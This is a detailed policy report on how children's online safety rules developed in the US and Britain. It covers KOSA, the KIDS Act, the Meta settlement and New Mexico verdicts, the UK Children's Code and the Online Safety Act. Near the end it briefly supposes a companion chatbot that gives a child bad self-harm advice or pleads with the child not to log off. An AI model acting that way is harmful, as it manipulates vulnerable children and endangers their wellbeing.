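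The *Paxton* ruling permits age checks for websites where pornography makes up a large share of the content. It does not settle whether a state can require them for social media, where most posts are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. In August 2025, the Supreme Court declined to block a Mississippi law that requires age checks and parental consent on social media. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed to leave the law in force for now but wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. *Paxton* also has little bearing on design codes or duties of care, which do more than keep minors away from one category of material.

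### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. It would give platforms a duty of care towards minors, make protective settings the default, and let young users switch off features such as infinite scroll. In July 2024 the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3, together with COPPA 2.0, but House leaders never put it to a vote. A Republican aide quoted in Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024) called the bill's goal noble but its solutions "very problematic" for free speech. The bill died when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

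The House then wrote a rival bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combines a dozen measures, including a weaker version of KOSA. It left committee in March 2026 on a party-line vote. After a bipartisan compromise, the House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes.

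The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version of KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, along with three bills on AI chatbots and toys (*Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The committee also voted 15 to 13 for the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks on pornography sites nationwide, but it must vote again because too few senators were present. After *Paxton*, the SCREEN Act would probably survive a constitutional challenge more easily than KOSA, yet it had much more trouble in committee.

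KOSA does not appear to have had a floor vote since. The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* described a crowded calendar and a Senate leader who might not want to spend time on the bill. By mid-November, according to Mollenkamp, senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a different measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. If KOSA does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

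### Duty of care and state law

The main dispute is over what duties platforms would have to minors. The table draws on Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) and CT Mirror (2026).

| | Senate KOSA | House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Exercise reasonable care in designing the platform | Maintain reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms covered | Include eating disorders, depression, anxiety, compulsive use, substance use disorders, and physical and sexual abuse | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling, financial harm from deceptive practices |

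Which harms a bill lists may matter as much as how it words the obligation. The House list is mostly conduct that the law already restricts. The Senate list includes illnesses that can have many causes, including lawful speech. Blumenthal says that KOSA concerns design and is "content neutral", and that regulators could not use it to sue over speech. This is convincing for autoplay, which a company can switch off without knowing what the next video is, but less so for a feed that recommends dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder, because the feed harms her through the content it selects.

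Civil liberties groups expect platforms to respond by removing anything risky. Critics cited by The Record fear that this would include educational material about being gay or eating healthily. Senator Edward Markey supports tighter privacy rules for teenagers, but he said in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and that the present FTC made this more worrying. The sponsors have narrowed the duty over the years, and some LGBTQ+ groups dropped their opposition after one revision. The remaining worry is fair, since whoever runs the FTC would influence what counts as reasonable care.

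The House version has not satisfied these critics either. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the government may punish people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign it. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects platforms to demand identity documents or face scans to show they knew who was a minor. House lawmakers had agreed to hold platforms responsible for what they should know about a user's age, which would close the loophole in COPPA's "actual knowledge" test.

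The other dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The KIDS Act originally overrode many state rules on children's safety. Under the June compromise, it sets a minimum that states can exceed. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the deal, says this expressly protects state laws with a duty of care. Senator Maria Cantwell disagrees, arguing that the language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Both could be partly right if the text protects stricter state statutes more clearly than it protects ordinary injury claims.

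A separate dispute over state AI laws complicates the negotiations. The White House wants Congress to override some of them, and Blackburn has discussed a deal that would pair an override with KOSA. Cantwell and Blumenthal oppose linking the two. The KIDS Act leaves state AI laws alone.

### Which delays were whose

Courts can delay only laws that legislators have passed. They account for all ten years of COPA's delay and for the delay to California's code since July 2024. Some of this delay protected people from bad law, as the birth control example in *Reno* shows, but some came from procedure and repeat appeals. Litigation delayed Texas' age checks only briefly because an appeals court let the state enforce them while the case continued.

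Congress has never enacted a federal duty of care for social media, so courts have had none to block. The legislative lag is now almost 23 years, counted from Facebook's launch in February 2004, and KOSA did not exist for the first 18 of them. Congress is also mostly responsible for the delay linked to Section 230. Judges interpreted the law broadly, but Congress could have narrowed it at any time, as it did for sex trafficking.

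Fear of losing in court may explain part of this inaction. House leaders cited the First Amendment when they dropped KOSA in 2024, though it is hard to tell whether that was their real reason. COPPA 2.0 is a rough test of this explanation, because extending data protections to under-17s raises fewer free speech problems than a duty to prevent depression. Markey first proposed covering teenagers in 2011. The Senate passed the current bill unanimously in March 2026, but it then stalled in the House, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). The House put its own version of teenagers' data protections into the KIDS Act, so both chambers have now approved the idea but still have not agreed on a text.

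## The states' lawsuit against Meta and the 2026 settlement

Most American teenagers will soon have a default limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, even though Congress has not passed a duty of care for social media. The limit comes from a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A federal judge in Oakland, California, signed the judgment on 26 August 2026. It binds Meta, which owns both apps, in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states obtained it using COPPA and their own consumer protection laws, some of which predate the web.

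### From leaked documents to a complaint

In September 2021, a month before Facebook renamed itself Meta, *The Wall Street Journal* began reporting on internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. On a 2019 slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that most of them thought Instagram helped or made no difference.

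The research was weak evidence of harm because it relied on teenagers' own views of what was causing their feelings. It was much better evidence of what Meta knew, which matters in a deception case because the states have to prove that the company's public assurances were misleading, not that Instagram caused a particular girl's depression.

The states' interest in Instagram predated the leak. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Nearly all of them joined an investigation of the industry that began that year, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). On 24 October 2023, a bipartisan group sued Meta in federal court, while other states sued in their own courts.

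According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that Meta broke state laws against unfair and deceptive practices by designing its apps to "ensnare" young people and misleading the public about the dangers. They also alleged that Meta violated COPPA by collecting and using data from children under 13. Meta disputed these claims and maintained that it had acted reasonably and lawfully.

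Other plaintiffs made the design argument under different legal theories. Families sued over negligence and defective products. New Mexico, which filed its own case in December 2023, also argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order the responsible party to end.

### Where Section 230 still protected Meta

Section 230 protects Meta from liability for what users post, but it helps little against deception claims, which concern the company's own statements, or COPPA claims, which concern the data it collects. Design claims are harder to classify because most of Instagram's features exist to show people other users' posts.

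The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) in the New Mexico case explains that judges ask whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. One precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let them sue because Snap could have fixed the danger without editing or removing anyone's posts. Nevada's highest court reasoned similarly about TikTok in 2025, and the highest court in Massachusetts did so about Meta in April 2026.

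In the multistate case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in October 2024 that Section 230 barred some claims about particular features, but let the deception claims and much of the rest proceed.

Meta lost its argument that Section 230 made it immune, but the law came up again when the court chose a remedy. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the New Mexico case, agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to addictive use. He still refused to order changes to these features, which critics object to most, because they determine how users' posts appear, and an order might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He was willing to restrict push notifications and "like" counts, which he considered least connected with content.

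Biedscheid's second reason for restraint was that only Meta was in his courtroom, and he expected teenagers to move to its competitors if he made Instagram much less convenient.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico's case went to trial first, and on 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, which dates from 1967. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, totaling $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if Meta had.

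A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by one user with a history of depression and anxiety. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance gets boost from $6M judgement against Meta, YouTube*. The $6 million total is trivial for either company, but individuals and school districts have filed thousands of similar lawsuits. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the states' settlement does not directly affect those lawsuits. Two thousand awards of that size would total $12 billion, though many plaintiffs will presumably win less or lose.

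The New Mexico trial also put more of Meta's internal records in front of a court:

- In a June 2019 document, staff reported that 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
- A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on the app.
- In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.
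- An August 2022 presentation found behaviour associated with problematic use in 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week.

These records go further than the body image slides because several of them concern features that Meta had built and could change. The evidence that Meta caused New Mexico's mental health crisis is less direct. Biedscheid relied on official warnings, testimony from clinicians and teachers, and trends such as a doubling of major depressive episodes among the state's young people in about nine years. Such trends can't separate Instagram's effect from those of other apps, poverty or abuse. He accepted that all of these contributed, but held that Meta was liable as long as it was a substantial factor.

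On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame. Under his order, the fund is in addition to the jury's penalty. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million.

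Meta may not pay for some time. It said it would appeal both the jury's verdict (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, 2026) and the August order (PBS). If it posts a bond, the five-year period for its new duties pauses during any appeal. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, said the appeal could take "months, if not years", according to public radio station KANW (2026).

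The order also covers AI chatbots, although New Mexico's lawyers relied on general law rather than a chatbot statute. Meta had argued that teenagers get around its age checks and safety tools, but it expressed surprise that they didn't use its chatbots as intended. Biedscheid thought such misuse was to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. Meta had launched its AI characters less than three years earlier. New Mexico did not need to start a new case because this one was already under way when evidence about the characters emerged.

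### What Meta agreed to change

The federal trial began on 18 August as a test case for four states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The two sides settled in the second week, after negotiating for more than two years. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that nobody gets everything they want from a settlement. The table compares the settlement with the New Mexico order, taking the settlement's terms from a detailed account in PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication.

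| | New Mexico order | Multistate consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent changes it |
| Overnight | No push notifications, 10pm to 7am | No push notifications, 10pm to 7am; apps blocked from midnight to 6am unless a parent lifts the block |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed from accounts they follow |
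| Oversight | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |
| Duration | 5 years | 5 years for time limits, 10 for most other terms |

Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the multistate deal was weaker than his state's order. It is weaker in one respect, because parents can't lift New Mexico's monthly limit. But that limit is 90 hours, or about three hours a day, and the order has no overnight block or auditor. The consent judgment also covers the feed, which Biedscheid thought he had no power to change. A company can agree to changes that a judge might not be able to impose, and it is less likely to appeal against them.

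The Maryland Attorney General calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", which is misleading. A parent can raise it, and time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards it. Meta can't suggest either activity to a teenager who has just reached the limit, but it has an incentive to promote longer videos. Messaging also stays available overnight.

The settlement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and prohibits misleading statements about safety features. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

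Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can examine internal data, and Meta must submit a plan to correct any serious failing. The public gets only an executive summary of each report, and the first will appear in late 2027 at the earliest. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the overnight block, so nobody yet knows whether they reduce the time teenagers spend online.

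### How many teenagers may pass as adults

*Meta's $17B Settlement Is Really an Age Assurance Mandate* (2026) points out that all the protections for teenagers depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. By August 2027, Meta must assess the age of every user in the states that settled. The agreement limits the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta may misclassify as adults. The limit is lower for younger teenagers and also depends on whether Meta licenses a commercial method or builds its own. The table shows the limits per 1,000 teenagers.

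| Age | Commercial method, after 1 year | Meta's own method, after 1 year | Meta's own method, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 16 to 17 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

With a commercial method, 30 of every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 could end up with adult accounts and none of the new limits. Outside testers must check each method every year, including how well it works for people of different races and for people with disabilities.

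The agreement also limits each user to completing a given check six times in two years. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of wrongly passing a teenager, six attempts would let through about 17% of teenagers (1 − 0.97⁶) instead of 3%. The true figure should be lower, because the same face tends to produce the same estimate each time. Still, the ceiling on errors would mean little if teenagers could keep trying.

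None of these ceilings limits how often Meta can mistake an adult for a teenager, so a system that classified everybody as a teenager would meet them all. Meta has a commercial reason not to do this, since it could no longer target advertising at adults, but it will probably ask many adults for proof of age. Anyone it has not assessed within 14 days of opening an account gets a teenager's account, regardless of the age they gave. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that the deal would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and put their privacy and free expression at risk.

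Children under 13 are harder to identify because few have identity documents or a purchase history. Biedscheid concluded that COPPA prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from them, even to check their ages. He thought it also hindered Meta in training software to recognise them. The FTC's February 2026 policy on age checks didn't reassure him, because the agency could change it. The consent judgment, by contrast, lets Meta keep data from under-13s to develop and test a model for detecting them. Meta must have a prototype within a year and run the model on all accounts within two.

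### $17.1 billion or $18 billion

The attorneys general announced a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. PPC Land examined the agreement's payment schedules, which give the following amounts in billions of dollars.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Contingent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | 11.66 | 5.02 | 16.68 |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
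| States' investigation and legal costs | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | 12.19 | 5.02 | 17.21 |

The guaranteed column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. The states' figure of $17.1 billion matches the first two rows without the legal costs. The second row is for settling claims that Facebook shared private information with outside companies such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and is unrelated to child safety.

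Meta's figure is about $0.8 billion higher than the total in the agreement's schedules, probably because it includes Texas. Meta counted 52 attorneys general, including the one for Texas, whereas the agreement lists 51 and names Texas only as a state that may still join. The difference is about what one large state would receive; Illinois, for example, gets up to $768 million. The difference also divides between guaranteed and contingent money in roughly the same proportion as the other states' shares.

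Florida has not signed either, though it may join later. The agreement discourages Meta from offering better terms to states that hold out. If Meta gives another state more money per resident in a pre-trial settlement within two years, it must pay the difference to all the states that have already settled.

### The condition on Snap, TikTok and YouTube

The contingent $5.02 billion depends mainly on what Meta's competitors do. Snap, TikTok and YouTube would all have to accept equivalent limits on teenagers' time, age assurance at least as strict as Meta's, and five years of independent audits. They could sign a binding commitment, or adopt the measures voluntarily and have an auditor certify them. A state or federal law requiring the same measures would also meet the condition.

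If all three comply, Meta's daily limit falls to 60 minutes on each app, the overnight block runs from 10pm to 7am, and the time limits last ten years instead of five. Meta owes the extra money only if each of the three with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states at least as much as Meta's contingent payments. If this never happens, Meta keeps the $5.02 billion.

Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though their agreement could cost it $5 billion, presumably because it is more worried about losing teenagers to apps without limits. Its appeal left out Snap, whose agreement is also necessary. The states have their own reasons to pursue the other companies, and some had started before the settlement. Illinois, for example, sued TikTok in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan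 Settlement with Meta* (2026).

The agreement also adds a new platform to the list of competitors if it is mainly for entertainment, social connection or discovering content, and at least five million American teenagers use it each month for an average of 30 minutes a day. The definition expressly excludes messaging, video games and products whose primary function is an AI chatbot. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can therefore switch to a companion chatbot, and its developer will not count as a competitor that has to adopt the limits, however many teenagers do this.

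There is a practical case for excluding chatbot companies, since adding them would make the condition harder to meet and rules about feeds and like counts would not suit them. The Illinois Attorney General and others separately asked AI companies in 2025 to stop chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children, but that request does not bind the companies as a consent judgment would.

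### What the settlement cost and how long it took

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. At that rate, it takes in the guaranteed $12.19 billion in 22 days, while YouTube took in the amount of its 2019 COPPA penalty in four. But Meta will pay in instalments over ten years, which come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. New Mexico's separate award of $942 million is about $440 per resident, while the other states will receive a little over $40 per resident, or about $60 if they get the contingent money. New Mexico could still lose some or all of its award on appeal.

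The changes to the apps may eventually cost Meta more than the payments, because people who spend less time on Instagram see fewer advertisements. Critics doubt that the changes go far enough. Kopp (2026), writing for the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* that holding young people's attention is Meta's business model and not a flaw in it. The new two-hour daily limit reduces the attention Meta can sell, but the company's incentives within those two hours are the same.

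Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Under its terms, the agreement does not set a standard of care or serve as a precedent in states that haven't joined, and other plaintiffs generally can't use it as evidence. The states gave up the chance of a verdict that might have helped the families and school districts still suing.

Meta agreed to buy Instagram on 9 April 2012, 14.4 years before the consent judgment. This report measures regulatory lag up to the first penalty, which came from a New Mexico jury in March 2026, 14 years after the agreement. The lag was 22 years if counted from Facebook's launch in 2004. All of it was enforcement lag, because the Unfair Practices Act is older than either service. The litigation was a small part of the total. About nine and a half years passed between the purchase of Instagram and the publication of Haugen's documents, then two years until the states' complaint,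 and just under three more until the settlement.

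## Britain's Children's Code and the design changes that followed

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, took full effect in September 2021. It rests on data protection law, as Britain had no online safety statute at the time. In July 2021, five years before the Meta judgment, Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts by default. Google turned off autoplay on YouTube for under-18s the same year.

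### A code made under a data protection act

In 2018 Parliament was already passing a Data Protection Act to accompany the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law on personal data that Britain kept a version of after Brexit. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a children's rights campaigner, used the bill to require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, to write a statutory code on age-appropriate design.

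The ICO called for evidence in 2018, consulted on a draft in 2019 and published the final text in January 2020. The Code came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had until September 2021 to comply, 3.3 years after the Act passed in May 2018. Britain's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act, took longer. The government published its first proposals in 2017, Parliament passed the law in October 2023, and its codes for protecting children took effect in July 2025.

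Kidron's route was quicker partly because she needed neither a new bill nor a new regulator. It also avoided much of the argument over free speech, since the Code governs what companies do with children's data and mostly doesn't regulate content.

The trade-off was a weaker legal instrument. In the foreword to the ICO's *Age appropriate design code*, the commissioner says it explains how the GDPR applies to children and is "not a new law". The ICO can't fine a company just for departing from the Code; it has to show a breach of the GDPR itself. But the ICO, tribunals and courts must take the Code into account.

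### Best interests, defaults, profiling and nudges

The Code's 15 standards apply to everyone under 18. The first is that companies should make the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. This phrase comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and is hard to apply on its own. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) cites evidence that the idea can be misunderstood and even abused.

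Other standards are more specific:

- Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking must be off.
- Profiling, which means using data about a child to predict what will interest them, must also be off by default. A company that turns it on has to protect the child from harmful effects, such as a feed of material that damages their health.
- Companies may not use "nudge techniques" to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.
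- Companies must assess the risks to children before using their data.

A company can depart from the rules on defaults if it has a "compelling reason" that takes account of the child's best interests. The rule on nudging concerns only privacy choices, so a notification that tempts a child back to an app at midnight doesn't obviously break it.

### Services "likely to be accessed" by children

The Code applies to any online service that children are likely to access, even if the company doesn't want them there. Unlike COPPA's knowledge test, this standard gives companies no reason to avoid learning their users' ages, because a service popular with 12-year-olds is covered even if the company doesn't know their ages.

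The ICO has had to explain the test several times. In September 2022 it clarified that even adult-only services are covered if a significant number of children are likely to use them, and in 2023 it consulted on detailed guidance. "Significant" means enough children to matter, and the ICO has declined to set a number. RPC's *ICO's new draft guidance on "likely to be accessed by children"* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that companies need to keep checking whether the Code applies, because a service can come within it as its audience changes.

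According to Wiggin's *ICO consults on draft guidance on meaning of "likely to be accessed"*, a service that attracts a significant number of children can either follow the Code's standards or keep children out with robust age checks. Following the standards for all users spares adults an identity check, but few companies that depend on targeted advertising will want to turn off profiling for everyone.

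The test is vague, and a small company may struggle to tell whether the Code covers it. A judge blocked California's copy of the Code mainly because it used similar wording.

### 128 changes at four companies

The fullest record of the changes companies made after the Code comes from two studies by the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics runs with the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity. The centre is not neutral about the Code. Steve Wood, who wrote both studies, oversaw the Code's development as deputy commissioner at the ICO, and Kidron chairs 5Rights, which funds the centre. But Wood published the full list of changes behind the first study, so anyone can check it.

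Wood wrote to 50 companies in late 2023 to ask what they had changed and why. Only eight replied, and none broke down its changes by law. The study therefore relies mostly on public announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap from 2017 to early 2024. Wood counted each change in an announcement separately, for a total of 128: 61 at Meta, 31 at TikTok, 25 at Google and 11 at Snap.

Wood also sorted the changes by type. Sixty-three were "by default", which protect children without anyone having to act, and 37 were tools, such as parental controls, that someone has to switch on. Another 21 gave users information, and seven improved support, such as ways to report abuse. Counting the entries in Wood's list gives these totals by year.

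| Year | All changes | Changes by default |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 0 |
| 2019 | 12 | 8 |
| 2020 | 10 | 4 |
| 2021 | 42 | 25 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 |
| 2023 | 30 | 12 |
| 2024 (early months) | 8 | 5 |

Only five announcements named a law as the reason for a change, and none named the Code, so Wood inferred the cause from what changed and when. The inference is fairly persuasive for 2021. Google switched off location history for under-18s and made teenagers' YouTube uploads private by default, which is close to what the Code asks for. The timing also fits, as 21 changes came in the summer or early autumn, around the deadline.

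But in 2021, 44 American attorneys general also told Facebook to drop its plans for a children's Instagram, and Frances Haugen's documents appeared. Some of that year's changes have little to do with data protection, such as a new way to report posts about eating disorders. Others may not have been new, since Wood's list has TikTok restricting direct messages to over-16s in both 2020 and 2021, and virtual gifts to adults in both 2019 and 2021. Without those two changes, 2021 would still be well ahead of any other year, so the peak looks real, though the exact count doesn't mean much.

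*UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (Mootz and Blocker, 2024) credited the Code with 91 changes on six platforms. It also relied on company announcements, and Wood used its list to fill gaps, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other.

The clearest case of the Code causing design changes is Poki, a much smaller company with a games website. 5Rights told Poki that it was breaching the Code by tracking children and sharing their data. After eight months of discussions, Poki restricted cookies, stopped precise location tracking and replaced profiled advertising. It made these changes only in Britain, which would be hard to explain without the Code.

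### From defaults to parental controls

The second study, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), covers 2024 to 2026 and also examines the Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Wood looked at 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, and recorded 108 changes. Only five platforms answered requests for information. The 108 changes can't be compared directly with the earlier 128, which came from four companies over seven years.

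Those four companies now most often added optional tools, especially parental controls, while the other platforms still most often changed their defaults. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* (2026) describes the large companies as having "pulled back" from protection by default. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests a more innocent explanation, that they may have already built most of their defaults, since a company can make a change such as setting teenagers' accounts to private only once. Either way, the newer tools are of limited use because few families switch them on. Snap told American senators that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, had parental controls.

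Age assurance had also become common. Posos Devrani reports that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one method, most often facial age estimation. But 11 platforms still relied only on users stating their own age, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), and independent audits of the other methods were rare.

### What would show that children are safer

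Wood warned in the first study that the changes were not enough to show that children were better protected. Children may claim to be adults when they open accounts, or change a protective default on the first day. The second study put more weight on outcomes and found that serious risks persisted. 5Rights concluded from it that children's safety "has not yet significantly improved". That may well be right, but a list of announcements can't show whether children are safer, so the study relied on other research for evidence of continuing harm.

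Better evidence would come from measuring how often children experience something specific, such as messages from unknown adults, before and after a change, and comparing them with similar children whom the change did not reach. Instagram's 2021 default made such a test possible. New accounts were private by default for everyone under 18 in some countries, but only for those under 16 in others. If unwanted messages to 16- and 17-year-olds fell more in the first group of countries, the default probably helped. Researchers would also need to know how many teenagers had switched the default off and how many were registered as adults.

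Meta holds most of those records. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, and Wood recommended that Britain introduce a similar duty. Ofcom has begun tracking children's exposure to harmful content before and after the Online Safety Act's duties took effect. This tracking should help researchers judge the newer law, but it began too late to provide a baseline for the Code.

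### The fines on TikTok, Imgur and Reddit

For several years the ICO enforced the Code mainly by questioning companies. It wrote to 55, assessed 44 and audited 11, but by May 2024 it had taken no formal action based on the Code.

The ICO's best-known penalty, a £12.7 million fine on TikTok in April 2023, was for breaches between May 2018 and July 2020, before the Code came into force. The ICO found that TikTok had used the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent and had not clearly explained to users what it did with their data. The ICO originally estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used TikTok in 2020, while The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) gives the figure as 1.75 million.

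TikTok's appeal lasted almost three and a half years without reaching the question of whether it had broken the law. British law requires the ICO to get a court's permission before fining anyone for using data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. TikTok argued that its users' videos were art, so the ICO should have asked a court first. A tribunal rejected this argument in June 2025. In *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal rejected it again, because collecting a child's data does not become artistic just because it helps distribute artistic videos. The judges called the delay "unfortunate" and advised the lower tribunal to be cautious about splitting cases in this way. They sent the remaining issues back, but TikTok dropped the appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay the fine.

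The ICO's fines in 2025 were for security failures, according to Slaughter and May's *Children's privacy in focus* (2026). In 2026 the ICO returned to children's data, issuing a fine of £247,590 over the image-sharing site Imgur and fining Reddit £14,472,500 in February. Reddit's terms barred under-13s, but it had no robust way of keeping them out, so the ICO found that Reddit had no lawful basis for using their data. Reddit had also failed to assess the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed users from the age of 13.

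Reddit introduced age checks for mature content in July 2025. But RPC's *Reddit fined £14.47m by ICO for unlawful processing of children's data* (2026) notes that new users still only had to state their age, which the ICO warned was easy to get around. Reddit appealed in April 2026 and withdrew the appeal in December, though it still disagreed with the decision (Smalley, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*, 2026).

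The regulatory lag for social media in Britain is 19.2 years, measured from Facebook's launch to the TikTok fine. The legislative lag is 14.3 years and the enforcement lag 4.9, since the GDPR's duties applied within days of the 2018 Act. If only fines for conduct after the Code took full effect count, the total is 22 years and ends with the Reddit fine, which came four and a half years after that date. The Code may have changed products well before then, which a measure based on fines misses.

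### The Code and chatbots

The Code covers a chatbot, like any other online service, if children are likely to use it and it processes their personal data. It applies whether or not users can share content with each other, a distinction that matters under the Online Safety Act.

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, in February 2023. That October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks to several million British users, including children aged 13 to 17. A risk assessment is one of the Code's 15 standards, but the legal duty to carry one out comes from the GDPR. The ICO closed the case without a penalty in May 2024, after Snap completed a fuller assessment. The seven months from launch to preliminary notice were very quick compared with social media regulation, but the notice was not binding, so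 it did not end the regulatory lag.

An assessment of data risks may not address what worries parents most about chatbots. The Code's rule on nudging would probably cover a companion chatbot that coaxed a child into revealing unnecessary personal details. The Code's standards less clearly cover one that gave bad advice about self-harm or pleaded with a child not to log off. The ICO could argue that such a chatbot was using the child's data in a way that harmed them, but it would need to connect the harm to the data.

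Posos Devrani notes that the ICO has not updated the Code for AI. The second study also finds it unclear why AI companies recently added protections for children, but suggests that American lawsuits over suicides and new state laws may have contributed.

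## Britain's Online Safety Act and the chatbots it missed

Unlike the Children's Code, the Online Safety Act deals mainly with what children see online and who can contact them. It became law on 26 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, but left out standalone chatbots, which generate their own replies without searching the live internet or letting users share content with each other.

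### The age checks that never started

Parliament first voted for online age checks in April 2017. The Digital Economy Act required commercial pornography sites to keep out under-18s, and ministers chose the British Board of Film Classification, which gives films their age ratings, to enforce it. Ministers missed their initial target of April 2018 and then set a start date of 15 July 2019. Weeks before the start date, they admitted that officials had forgotten to give the European Commission the notice that EU law required, and postponed the checks again. In October 2019 a new government dropped the checks, saying its planned law on online harms would serve the same purpose.

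The 2017 law had faults. It didn't cover social media, where many children came across pornography, and the privacy standard for age-check companies was voluntary. But its replacement was slow to arrive. The first draft of the new bill, in 2021, left out sites that published only their own pornography, and the government added them in 2022. Age checks became compulsory across pornography sites on 25 July 2025, six years after the abandoned start date. The commencement lag was 8.2 years, counted from the 2017 Act.

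### Where 21 years went

The table shows how long each stage of the Online Safety Act took, starting from Facebook's launch.

| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's launch to the government's first proposals | February 2004 to October 2017 | 13.7 |
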